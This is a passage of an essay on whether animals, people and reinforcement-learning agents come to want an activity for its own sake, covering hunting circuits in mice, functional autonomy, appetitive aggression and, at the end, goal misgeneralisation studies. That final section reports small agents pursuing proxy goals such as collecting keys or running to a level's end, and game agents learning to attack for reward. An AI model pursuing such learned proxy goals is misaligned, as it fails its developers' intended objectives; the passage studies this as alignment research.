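Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Zona incerta GABAergic neurons integrate prey-related sensory signals*, came closest to finding both properties in one set of neurons. When they activated the GABA neurons of the zona incerta, mice attacked crickets sooner and captured them faster. Mice that had never met a cricket also bit more, so they could not have been acting on a memory of eating one. According to ShanghaiTech University's *Novel Predatory Hunting and Reward Feeding Mechanism Discovered* (2019), the stimulated mice attacked artificial prey but not other mice, which argues against a general increase in aggression. When the researchers silenced the neurons, the mice stopped attacking and eating crickets.

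With no prey in the cage, stimulation made mice that were already full eat in binges, bite the food tray and chew their bedding and droppings. When they had fatty food, they gnawed much of it to pieces without swallowing it.

Zhao and colleagues then activated only the neurons that connect to the periaqueductal grey. This improved hunting, but five mice ate no more fatty food than usual during 90-minute sessions. A different connection, from the zona incerta to part of the thalamus, promotes feeding. The zona incerta therefore seems to drive hunting and feeding through partly separate connections. The separation isn't complete, because stimulating the hunting connection also made mice gnaw at nothing in particular.

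To test whether the mice wanted the stimulation, the researchers put them in a chamber where the laser was on only when they were on one side. The mice spent more time on that side. In another test, the mice could poke their noses into a port to get three seconds of laser light. They poked far more than control mice whose neurons didn't respond to light, and they kept going when each reward required two more pokes than the last.

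The mice were working for the laser, not for access to a hunt, since no cricket was available. The result bears on hunting only if a natural hunt activates the same neurons in a similarly rewarding way. Some evidence supports this. In recordings from three mice, the neurons' activity rose while the mice tracked and captured a cricket, but not while they ate it. The neurons also responded more strongly to crickets than to fatty food or small textured objects.

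It is also unclear whether the reward comes from the hunting route itself. Mice worked hard for the laser when it activated whole neurons that connect to the periaqueductal grey, but those neurons also branch to several other regions. When the laser reached only the fibre ends in the periaqueductal grey, mice still preferred the side with the laser, but they poked only slightly more, and the maximum number of pokes they would make for one reward showed no statistically significant increase. Some of the reward may therefore come from the other branches. Each test of this maximum used only five mice, so the difference between the two kinds of stimulation could also be due to chance.

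Another test suggests that the stimulation does not simply make mice hungry. The researchers restricted the diet of five mice and trained them to poke for sugar water when a light came on. Greater hunger should have made them poke more, but activating the zona incerta interrupted their poking. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the laser stimulation competed with the sugar as a reward. Gnawing may also have kept the mice from poking.

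### Hunger, fear, movement and curiosity

The brain circuits for hunting and feeding overlap a good deal. Stimulating the lateral hypothalamus, the central amygdala or the zona incerta can make mice eat or gnaw, and ghrelin, a hormone the gut releases during hunger, activates some zona incerta neurons. Killing without eating doesn't rule out hunger as the motive. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 review that an unpleasant state associated with hunger could drive a hunt that doesn't end in a meal.

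Roman-Ortiz, Guevara and Clem (2021), in *GABAergic basal forebrain projections to the periaqueductal gray promote food consumption*, prompted well-fed mice to both eat and hunt by stimulating neurons in the basal forebrain. The mice ate more food, gnawed wood from a willow branch and, when there was nothing to chew, lifted their empty paws to their mouths. They also hunted crickets, battery-powered toy bugs and a remote-controlled car, although no mouse hunted the toys without stimulation. When the cricket or toy bug was motionless, the mice went back to eating movements. Stimulating only these neurons' connection to the periaqueductal grey produced the same mix of behaviours, so the signals for hunting and eating do not always reach that region by separate routes.

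Yet hunting and eating look quite different within the periaqueductal grey itself. In *Periaqueductal gray neurons encode the sequential motor program in hunting behavior*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2021) recorded from 618 neurons in ten mice. The neurons fired an average of 5.7 times a second before the hunt, 9.1 times during the chase, 8.0 times during the attack and only 3.8 times during the meal. Firing rose even during chases and attacks that failed. When the researchers silenced one type of neuron during the chase, the mice took longer to attack, but the time they spent eating did not change.

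That is good evidence that hunting and eating are controlled separately, but it does not show that they have separate motives. A person uses different muscles to cook and to chew, and may still cook only in order to eat. The distinction matters for all of these experiments, because it is much easier to show that a circuit controls an activity than that the animal wants the activity for its own sake.

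Stimulation might also make mice hunt more by making them less afraid. The mice whose basal forebrain was stimulated froze less when they heard a tone they had learned to associate with electric shocks. Some lateral hypothalamus neurons also promote hunting partly by suppressing defensive responses. If a mouse already wants a cricket but is afraid of it, reducing its fear will make it attack more without changing what it wants.

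Faster movement is another possible explanation. In *The tectonigral pathway regulates appetitive locomotion in predatory hunting in mice*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2021) activated a pathway that carries information about running speed to dopamine neurons, and mice approached prey faster and more often. Blocking the pathway slowed their approach without affecting how they fled. A mouse could therefore seem keener to hunt because it runs faster towards things it already wants. Many zona incerta neurons also respond to movement, and in one set of recordings 28 of 44 became more active as the mouse sped up. However, speed alone would not make a mouse work to receive laser stimulation, and stimulating the basal forebrain increased hunting without making mice cover more ground in an open arena.

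Curiosity is harder to rule out. The zona incerta is also involved in seeking out new things, and the 2023 review suggests that hunting may be one of several investigative behaviours it motivates. *Control of feeding by a bottom-up midbrain-subthalamic pathway* suggests a link between the circuits for exploration and for eating. *Lateral Hypothalamus Calcium/Calmodulin-Dependent Protein Kinase II α Neurons Encode Novelty-Seeking Signals* connects a group of neurons in the lateral hypothalamus with both novelty-seeking and eating prey. If curiosity drives the chase, the mouse still has an intrinsic desire, but it is a desire to investigate things that move. Killing would then result from investigating something small enough to bite.

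### How the evidence fares on the five signs

| Sign | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence without payoff | Cats went on stalking and killing mice they didn't eat | Strong for continuing to hunt, though a reflex explains some of it |
| Working for access | Stimulated cats learned a maze to reach a rat | Moderate, because the current may have affected other desires |
| Preference over the payoff | Cats left their food to kill a rat | Moderate, because the food was still there afterwards |
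| Rebound after deprivation | Daily play reduced the prey that pet cats brought home | Weak and indirect |
| Seeking new occasions | Well-fed pet cats still bring home prey | Mixed, because full carnivores may search less |

The evidence for a desire to hunt is better in cats than in mice, even though the mouse experiments are far more precise. Leyhausen's cats kept stalking after they had stopped eating, without an electrode, and Adamec's cats interrupted a meal to kill. In the maze experiment, cats in a hunting state learned something new to reach their prey, which we would not expect from a reflex or a habit. A desire to hunt that is partly independent of the desire to eat explains these results more simply than hunger alone, though hunger clearly adds to it.

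None of these experiments kept cats from hunting for a while and then measured whether they hunted more than usual. This missing test for rebound is the largest gap in the evidence. The finding that cats hunt less after play is only indirect evidence of rebound, because the same cats might not hunt more after a week without play.

The evidence on whether fed predators seek out chances to hunt is mixed. Pet cats with full bowls catch wild animals, but they also go outside to patrol their territory and may come across prey on the way. Kruuk's view is that full carnivores search less but still kill what they find. This would explain both the surplus killing and much of what pet cats bring home. On this view, a predator's desire to hunt depends heavily on the presence of prey, and a well-fed cat in an empty garden may not want to hunt until something moves.

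## Studies of animals and people who learn an activity within a lifetime

Some people hoard money they will never spend. Nobody inherits a taste for banknotes, so at least part of that desire must form during their lives. In *Utilitarianism*, the philosopher John Stuart Mill explained it by association. At first, money is no more appealing than a heap of shiny pebbles, and people want it only for what it buys. But because money so regularly gets them other things, some people come to want the money itself, often more than they want to spend it. Mill thought that people could come to love virtue in the same way.

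Mill also held that people desire only happiness, by which he meant pleasure and freedom from pain, so he had to say money becomes part of the miser's happiness. G. E. Moore objected in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that this is a contradiction, because coins aren't a kind of pleasure. If the miser wants the coins themselves, he wants something other than pleasure, and if he wants the pleasure of owning them, the coins are still a means. Sober and Wilson's question about parents is similar, and behaviour doesn't settle either question. But on both readings the miser no longer wants money just for what it buys.

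In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport based a theory of personality on motives that become functionally autonomous, meaning that they grew out of earlier motives but no longer depend on them. His example is a sailor who went to sea to earn a living, became a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. He also cited an experiment in which rats scratched at a sticky coating on their ears and kept scratching after it was gone.

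The rats may have acted just out of habit, and the sailor may have loved the sea from the first voyage. The theory also doesn't predict which means will become ends. Many people commute for 30 years to earn a living, but few of them miss commuting when they retire.

### What happens when the reward stops

In the laboratory, things that animals value only because they lead to food usually lose their value when the food stops. In the 1930s, B. F. Skinner taught rats that the click of a food dispenser meant a pellet, then gave them a lever that produced the click but no pellet. The rats learned to press it, which showed that the click had become a secondary reinforcer, but their pressing soon faded.

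The decline can take much longer if the signal was unreliable. In 1957, Donald Zimmerman trained rats with a signal that only sometimes led to a reward, and they later worked for the signal alone far longer than Skinner's rats had. They may just have been slow to notice the change. If every click has brought food, a single click without food is unusual, but if only one click in ten has brought food, a run of 20 clicks without any will happen by chance about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). An animal that keeps working long after the reward stops can therefore still be working for the reward.

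Money is a poor example for Mill's purposes because it never stops buying things. Skinner's click lost its effect once food stopped following it, but the miser's association between money and other goods has never been tested that way. Allport's banker is a better example, since he no longer earns anything from sailing.

Some animals work for food even when free food is available. In 1963, Glen Jensen gave 200 rats a choice between a dish of pellets and a bar that delivered the same pellets one at a time. Most rats pressed for some of their food, and the more practice they'd had at the bar, the more of their food they got by pressing. That is roughly what Allport would predict. But in 1969 Allen Neuringer found that pigeons and rats would work for food with free food present even if they hadn't first learned to work for it while hungry, so such practice isn't necessary.

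Animals may be drawn to work for food they could have free because working lets them find out whether a second source is still available. Ian Inglis and colleagues favoured this explanation in a 1997 review, and noted that animals do less of this work when they are hungrier or the work is harder. Animals also worked less when experimenters paired the free food with the same sounds and lights that came with earned food.

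Cats are an exception. Mikel Delgado and colleagues (2021) offered 17 pet cats food in a puzzle and the same food in an open tray, and the cats ate more from the tray. Cats that will leave a meal to kill a rat are evidently interested in something specific, such as prey, rather than in working for food in general.

Long practice can also lead an animal to keep performing an action after it stops valuing the outcome. In 1982, Christopher Adams let rats press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets repellent to them. Rats that had earned 100 pellets cut back on pressing, while rats that had earned 500 pressed as much as before. This is the standard example of a habit that survives outcome devaluation, though researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect of long training in people. It offers little support for Mill, because nobody showed that the heavily trained rats would make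 any effort to get to the lever.

### When payment reduces interest

Experiments in the 1970s suggested that paying people for an activity can reduce their interest in it, the opposite of what we would expect if pairing an activity with rewards made people want it for its own sake. Edward Deci (1971) had 24 students solve block puzzles over three sessions and left them alone for part of each session, when they could continue with the puzzles or read a magazine. In the second session, half of them earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In the third, when nobody was paid, those students spent less of their free time on the puzzles than in the first. The effect was weak enough that chance could plausibly explain it.

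Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) found a clearer effect in 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some children drew to win a certificate, some received the certificate as a surprise, and some got nothing. A week or two later, the pens were back in the classroom, with no prize offered. The children who had drawn for the certificate spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with 17% for those who had received nothing and 18% for those who had been surprised. The surprised children got the same certificate, so the reward itself did not reduce drawing. Lepper and colleagues suggested an explanation they called overjustification, in which children who expected a prize concluded that they were drawing to get it.

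Reviewers of the later experiments disagreed about how general the effect is. Judy Cameron and David Pierce (1994) combined 96 studies and found that rewards caused no overall loss of interest. Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan (1999) combined 128 and found that tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on the task by about a third of a standard deviation, although praise increased it. Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce replied in 2001 with a review of 145 studies. They accepted that tangible rewards reduce interest when people like the task, expect the reward and don't have to do the task especially well to get it. But they found that rewards increased the time people later spent on dull tasks.

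The result for dull tasks is more relevant because Mill and Allport were writing about things that people didn't originally care for. It gives their idea some support, but spending a few extra minutes on a puzzle in an otherwise empty room is weak evidence that a person wants to do it. They might continue because they had become better at it or half expected to be paid again.

### Male mice that work for a fight

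The evidence is much stronger for fighting. At New York University, neuroscientists put a panel with two holes into the home cages of 76 male mice. About five seconds after a mouse poked its nose into one hole, it got a brief visit from a weaker male that had lost many fights. The other hole did nothing, and the mice got no food or water for poking. After 6 to 10 days of training, 43 of the 76 had learned to poke for the visitor, and on the last day they attacked it on 97% of trials. Eighteen of the other 33 stopped poking that hole altogether. The 33 readily learned a similar task for water, so they weren't poor learners in general.

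Defence of territory can't explain why the mice poked, since a male that only wanted rivals out of its cage wouldn't summon one. A desire for company is a more plausible explanation, because *Operant social self-administration in male CD1 mice* reports that males of one common laboratory strain will press a lever just to meet another male through a mesh. But in the New York experiment, the mice poked less when the visitor was in a perforated enclosure that prevented an attack. They also poked less when the visitor was a male that hadn't already been beaten, so they may have wanted to win more than to fight.

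The mice poked only as a means of getting a visitor they could attack. They poked less when visitors stopped coming, and they changed holes when the researchers swapped which one brought a visitor. The part of the hypothalamus that controls attack was also involved in seeking a chance to attack. Many of its neurons changed their activity as a mouse poked, before any visitor was there, and silencing the region reduced poking.

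In *Compulsive Addiction-like Aggressive Behavior in Mice*, Golden, Heins and colleagues (2017) used more demanding tests from research on drug addiction. Older males pressed a lever for the chance to attack younger ones, and resumed pressing after enforced abstinence or after punishment had made them stop. In a large group of these males, about 19% pressed more than the others as the number of presses required for an attack rose, were less likely to choose food over an attack, and kept attacking despite punishment.

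The 19% figure comes from a strain and a sex that fight readily. Experimenters in this field also often test males beforehand and exclude the 20–30% that don't attack. If they exclude a quarter, 19% of the rest is about 14% of all males.

An attack does not by itself show that a mouse wanted to fight. In *Attack Repertoires in Outbred Male CD1-Mice Are Associated with Nucleus Accumbens Neuroligin-2*, Goodwin, Anumolu and colleagues (2026) randomly divided males that had attacked in a preliminary test into two groups. One group had to press a lever for an opponent, while the other received opponents about as often without pressing. Over seven days, the first group pressed more and more readily, but both groups attacked on a similar share of trials and for about as long. Their patterns of brain activity differed. Attacks by mice bred for aggression likewise do not by themselves show that those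 mice want to fight.

### What winning adds

Most of these males were willing to attack before they learned to press the lever, so those experiments don't show that practice created the desire. To study what practice changes, Stagkourakis, Spigolon and colleagues (2020), in *Experience-dependent plasticity in an innate social behavior is mediated by hypothalamic LTP*, put another male into the cages of 138 male mice once a day for five days. Most of the residents became more aggressive. The increase levelled off by the fourth day, and they were still more aggressive up to three months later. Winning had strengthened a connection between the amygdala region and the attack neurons in the hypothalamus. Training had more effect when the researchers artificially strengthened this connection and less when they weakened it.

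About 23% of the males remained unaggressive, even though the mice were genetically almost identical. These males had less testosterone, and when the researchers gave them more, they also responded to the training. Repeated encounters therefore made a male a fighter only if he was already in a condition to attack and win.

Longer winning streaks change mice further. In The Transmitter's *Synaptic changes shape winning mice into bullies*, the neuroscientist Dayu Lin describes males that won on 1, 5 or 10 consecutive days. Only the ten-day winners attacked strangers faster than familiar opponents, and they were no less aggressive after a week alone. Lin thinks aggression had become a trait of these animals. But according to NYU's *Artificial Triggering of the Plasticity Cascade in VMHvl Cells Enhances Aggression*, the final analysis included only males that had attacked and won consistently,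 so it can't be used to estimate how many mice would develop this way.

Another experiment from Lin's group comes closer to what Allport had in mind. NYU Langone Health's *Findings May Shed Light on Waning Effectiveness of Antipsychotic Drugs* reports that silencing dopamine cells in inexperienced male mice prevented them from fighting at all, while stimulating those cells made them attack for twice as long. In males with a lot of fighting experience, neither change affected how long they attacked. Dopamine was necessary for learning to fight but not for continuing. Fighting may have become desirable independently of the signal that first reinforced it, or it may have become a habit.

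Testing whether an activity rebounds after deprivation should help to distinguish desire from habit, because a habit doesn't grow stronger while the animal is prevented from performing it. In *Neurotransmitter Genes in the Nucleus Accumbens*, Kudryavtseva, Smagin and colleagues (2025) let male mice win fights on 20 consecutive days, then kept them from fighting for 14 days. Afterwards the mice spent longer at the partition separating them from an opponent, and longer attacking once it was removed, than they had before the break. *Modeling fighting deprivation effect in mouse repeated aggression paradigm* (2011) reports that access to females or sweet water during such a break seems to make little difference.

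This is the most direct evidence of rebound for any activity discussed so far, but it has two weaknesses. First, the winners were also hyperactive after the break, so fighting may have increased as part of a general agitation. Second, living alone makes male mice aggressive even if they have never fought. Dai and Lin (2025), in *Dopamine modulation of aggression*, describe several weeks of isolation as a standard way to produce aggression. To rule out isolation as the cause, experimenters would need to compare the winners with males that had lived alone for just as long without fighting.

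Some male mice fight when it brings them nothing else, work for the chance to fight, prefer fighting to food, and fight more after a break. No other animal in this section shows so many signs of wanting an activity for its own sake. Female hamsters show signs of it too. *Aggression Results in the Phosphorylation of ERK1/2 in the Nucleus Accumbens* reports that they spend more time in places where they have fought, and attack sooner once they have experience. But Dai and Lin call aggression an innate behaviour that depends on circuits present before any fight. Winning strengthens an inherited desire, which is a smaller change than creating a desire for something the animal used to do only as a means to something else.

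### Fighters who enjoyed violence

The psychologists Thomas Elbert, Roland Weierstall and Maggie Schauer argue that people can acquire a similar taste. They call it appetitive aggression, meaning violence that a person finds pleasurable, and suggest it grew out of the motives that once made men good hunters. Weierstall and Elbert's Appetitive Aggression Scale has 15 items, each scored from 0 to 4 in an interview, for a maximum of 60. Interviewers ask, for instance, whether it is exciting to make an opponent suffer, and whether the person wanted to become crueller as they got used to cruelty. *When combat prevents PTSD symptoms* explains that the items draw partly on the diagnostic criteria for addiction, and that researchers have used the scale with more than 1,600 former combatants.

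*Appetitive Aggression as a Resilience Factor against Trauma Disorders* reports scores from 0 to 31, with an average of 6, among German veterans of the Second World War. *Analyzing the microfoundations of human violence in the DRC* reports scores from 11 to 52 among fighters in the Democratic Republic of Congo, so even the lowest Congolese score was nearly twice the German average. Militia fighting may produce a stronger taste for violence than service in a conscript army, but the Germans were also looking back over more than 60 years, in a country where few people would admire them for saying they had enjoyed the violence.

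People who score high on appetitive aggression tend to have fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), such as nightmares and flashbacks. Among the German veterans, each additional standard deviation of appetitive aggression was associated with about 0.3 standard deviations less lifetime PTSD, after controlling for how many kinds of traumatic event they had experienced. Köbach, Schaal and Elbert (2015), in *Combat high or traumatic stress*, interviewed 213 former members of armed groups in eastern Congo. Those who had committed more kinds of violence reported more appetitive aggression, but not more symptoms of trauma. A later study, *Violent Offending Promotes Appetitive Aggression Rather than Posttraumatic Stress*, found the same among former combatants in Burundi.

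"Promotes" is stronger than the evidence allows, because these interviews took place after the violence. Suppose a tenth of recruits enjoy hurting people from the start and commit 20 attacks each, while the others commit 5 each. Researchers who interviewed them all afterwards would find a strong link between violence and enjoyment, even if fighting had changed nobody. Measuring how much recruits enjoy violence before they first fight and again afterwards would be a better test.

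Studying fighters who never chose to join avoids part of this problem. *When combat prevents PTSD symptoms* studied former child soldiers in northern Uganda, where rebels recruited largely by abducting children. An abducted child can't have joined out of a love of violence. But a child whose commanders punish reluctance has a good reason to act enthusiastic, and may later remember that enthusiasm as real. Even among abducted children, those who disliked violence least at the start may have done more of it.

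Memory and the interview itself create further difficulties. Someone who has nightmares about a battle is less likely to describe it as exciting, which would produce the link with PTSD even if enjoyment gave no protection. Most of the scale's items are also about feelings. Few come close to the tests that the mice passed, though one in *Growing up in armed groups*, a study of Congolese child soldiers, is about whether the person stops caring about being killed during a fight. The reports still have some value, because many former fighters say they craved violence and it would be odd if all of them were wrong.

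### Soldiers whom killing harmed

Other research finds that killing does lasting harm to many who do it. Shira Maguen and colleagues (2010) studied 2,797 American soldiers who had returned from Iraq. About 40% said that they had killed someone or been responsible for a death. Those soldiers reported more PTSD symptoms, alcohol abuse and anger than the others, even after the researchers allowed for how much combat each had seen. Rachel MacNair found a similar pattern among American Vietnam veterans.

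These findings are compatible with Köbach's. An average can hide a minority who react in the opposite way, much as a fifth of Golden's mice reacted differently from the rest. The fighters' surroundings also differ. A militia may reward a fighter for cruelty and give him friends who admire it, whereas an American soldier comes home to people who mostly regard killing as a terrible necessity. If that explains part of the difference, then the appeal of killing still depends partly on what it brings, including praise and status, which is more typical of an instrumental desire than an intrinsic one.

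Some writers go further and claim that most people strongly resist killing. They often rely on S. L. A. Marshall, an American army historian, who wrote in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that no more than 15–25% of American riflemen in the Second World War fired their weapons in a given battle. In 1988, the historian Roger Spiller reported that he could find no statistics behind this figure, and that an officer who had accompanied Marshall to interviews with soldiers couldn't recall him asking who had fired. The figure should probably be disregarded. Even if it were accurate, it wouldn't necessarily show a resistance to killing, because a rifleman might hold his fire if he was frightened, couldn't see anyone to shoot at or didn't want to give away his position.

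People who come to enjoy violence, however many there are, may be like the mice, with training and experience releasing something already present. Anger, rivalry and the excitement of a chase existed long before armies, so a soldier who learns to love combat wasn't indifferent to begin with. Block puzzles are a better test of whether practice alone can turn a means into an end, because our ancestors didn't need to solve them to survive. But the puzzle experiments lasted only a few sessions, so they don't test the effect of years of practice, such as Allport's sailor had at sea.

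## Controlled experiments with small reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers can give small artificial agents long practice with little time and hardware. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million steps in about 30 hours on one graphics chip. They also chose the reward function, so they knew exactly what earned reward during training and could afterwards separate it from the activity.

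### Keys and chests

One of their games scatters keys and chests through a maze. An agent picks up a key by touching it. If it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. The test mazes held twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

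In the test mazes, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The top right corner of the screen shows the keys an agent already holds, and occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the displayed keys while chests remained unopened.

This is persistence without payoff, the first of the five signs. It is weaker evidence that the agents preferred keys to chests, because they lost little reward by collecting a spare key. Each step of delay reduced the value of a later reward by 0.1%, so a detour of 20 steps reduced the value of the remaining chests by about 2%. An agent chasing the displayed keys lost much more, since it gave up chests altogether. But that behaviour also suggests the agent was drawn to anything on the screen that looked like a key, whether or not it could pick it up. Langosco and colleagues don't report how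 many surplus keys the agents took.

In the boxes experiment, the search could attach a reward to opening boxes. Here the agent never got a reward for a key, so any desire for keys must have come from training on chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were an easier target to learn because an agent comes across keys more often than rewards.

### CoinRun and its quick fix

Langosco and colleagues called this kind of failure "goal misgeneralisation". The agent competently pursues a proxy goal that coincided with the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

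Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reproduced the original result in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find coins everywhere. A later method, described in *CoinRun* (2023), let an agent keep learning on the test levels without any information about rewards there, and the agent learned to go for the coin.

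CoinRun also showed that an agent's learned values can fail to match its behaviour. The network produced both a policy and a value function. The value function gave high estimates near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin had no detectable effect on them. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the agent had wanted what its value function rated most highly, it would have stopped at the wall, but it ran straight through in all 114 trials in which it got there. In the corridor example, the policy followed directly from the learned values, but in a larger network someone who reads only the value function may misjudge what the agent will pursue.

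### When a wrong goal survives nearly perfect training

Two per cent was enough in CoinRun, but other tasks may need more. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when a wrong goal can survive training. They call a level distinguishing if an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly on it and still do badly on the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β the larger share after release. Let *C* be an amount of reward that an agent pursuing the proxy perfectly can lose on any distinguishing level. Scores on each level run from 0 to 1, and training may stop once the average score is within ε of the best possible.

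Their first theorem is that if α is no greater than ε, some policy passes training, pursues the proxy goal perfectly after release, and then falls short of the best possible score by more than β*C*. It passes training because pursuing the proxy loses no score on ordinary levels and at most 1 on distinguishing levels. The average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance.

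Suppose that 1% of training levels distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one, and that training stops once the agent's average score is within 0.01 of the best possible. An agent with the wrong goal can meet that threshold. If 90% of levels distinguish the two goals after release, and an agent with the wrong goal can lose more than half the available reward on each of them, its average score can fall more than 0.45 below the best possible.

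The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. Whether training finds it depends on inductive bias, and small details of the set-up can matter. In one of the team's tasks, the network received six copies of the map showing the proxy object and only a single copy of the map showing the true object. When the researchers cut the six copies to one, ordinary training became much less likely to produce the wrong goal.

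Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of what was possible. They measure this shortfall, called regret, as

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

where *V* is the expected reward of policy π on level θ. Minimax regret training looks for the policy that does best by this measure on whichever mix of levels is worst for it. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle act perfectly on every one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets after release. This is the second theorem.

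The guarantee requires that developers can create distinguishing levels and that the reward function is correct on those levels. It also weakens if the agent can't see everything relevant, because two levels that look the same may require different actions. Training on the levels with the lowest reward is simpler but failed badly. In the cheese mazes, the programs that chose levels this way mostly collected mazes with the cheese walled off, and the agents learned nothing from those.

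Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the remedy in three small mazes. One was a new version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing levels. The table shows roughly how common distinguishing levels had to be before ordinary training, on a fixed mix of levels, produced the intended goal.

| Task | What earned reward | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
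|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys | 10% |

Below those shares, agents did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy on distinguishing levels. In keys and chests, no agent could use more than three keys in a distinguishing level, so the researchers tracked how many keys agents carried, and these counts also showed agents pursuing the wrong goal. More training helped only a little. On the dish task, agents given 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training still did worse at the lowest shares than agents given 200 million steps with most of the regret-based methods.

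The regret-based methods kept a store of levels with high estimated regret and trained on them repeatedly. In the corner task, all of them produced the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method also made edited copies of the stored levels. When the researchers gave it the exact best score for each level, it produced the intended goal in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to one in 100,000.

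In practice nobody has the exact best score. For one keys-and-chests level, the researchers had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collection to find it. The realistic alternative is to use the agent's highest score so far on that level, but with this estimate the same method did worse in keys and chests than ordinary training. An agent rarely gets a high score by luck in a maze with few chests, so there was little evidence that it could do better, and the levels that would have exposed its taste for keys looked like levels on which it was already doing well.

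### A target inside the network

These experiments infer the goal from behaviour. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for it inside one of the networks Langosco's team had trained. During training, the cheese had always been in the 5-by-5 area of squares at the top right corner of the maze. The researchers tested the network in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. It reached the cheese about 71% of the time, so it hadn't simply learned to seek the corner. It was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for path length.

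About halfway through, the network computes 128 grids of numbers, each a rough map of the maze. Eleven of these grids marked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced those eleven with grids from a maze where the cheese was in a different place, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the replacement grids came from a maze where the cheese was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers often made the agent ignore the cheese and head for the matching spot in the maze.

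A memorised series of turns has no such target to move. But moving the target this way worked less well for spots far from the route to the corner, and never as well as moving the cheese itself, so the network must also have tracked the cheese by other means. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursued several goals, depending on the situation.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a goal outlasts the training that produced it. They trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, many in two stages with a different target in each. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. The choices were fairly consistent. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often.

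Agents that had learned to seek one object and then another kept a preference for the features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, and the second object's new feature became less attractive than it would otherwise have been. A simplified version of Brown and Young's model explains both effects. In this version, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises both equally until the sum reaches 4. After training on a black diamond, black and diamond are each worth 2. Training on a red cross then makes red and cross worth 2 each and leaves diamond at 2, because nothing in the second stage changes it. If the second target is a red diamond, the sum starts at 2, so diamond rises to 3 and red only to 1.

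This resembles Allport's sailor, whose love of the sea outlasted his need to earn a living there. But in these two-stage runs the first object was absent from the second stage, so the agents had no chance to learn that reaching it no longer brought a reward. Skinner's rats did learn that the click no longer led to food, and they stopped pressing the lever. Brown and Young also trained only one agent on each sequence of targets, so some individual results may be due to chance.

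It is hard to predict from one experiment to the next which features an agent will come to value. Shape usually counted for more than colour in these mazes, but in an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

### Agents that learn to attack

In experiments on contests, attack was a means, as keys were. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a game called Gathering, in which two learning agents earned 1 point for each apple they collected. An agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other player for a while. Hits earned no points, so the only reason to attack was to have the apples to oneself.

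After 40 million steps, agents fired more often where apples regrew slowly and where a hit player stayed away for longer. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also attacked more readily. The apples gained by an attack come later. If each step of delay takes 1% off an apple's value, an apple 50 steps away keeps about 61% of its value, but if each step takes off 10%, it keeps only about 0.5%. Where apples were very plentiful, even the patient agents didn't learn to attack. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) describes a similar game with more players, in which fighting spread as apples ran short. When only one of the twelve players could attack, it collected more apples than the others.

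Agents therefore came to attack often roughly where attacking increased their reward, as we would expect if they had learned it as a means to reward. This doesn't show whether a trained agent would stop once attacking no longer increased its reward, and no published experiment seems to have tested that. Leibo and colleagues came close when calculating the payoffs of different strategies. They appear to have put agents trained in worlds with scarce resources into plentiful ones, but they reported how much reward the agents earned and not how often they attacked.

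*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for groups of agents, also comes close to the needed experiment. In one game, players earn reward by painting walls to claim them. Its designers produced aggressive players by training them alongside others that got extra reward for zapping people, though the aggressive players got no such reward themselves. In another scenario of the same game, the agents under test meet a visitor that does nothing. Nobody seems to have put the aggressive players with the idle visitor and counted how often they zapped it.

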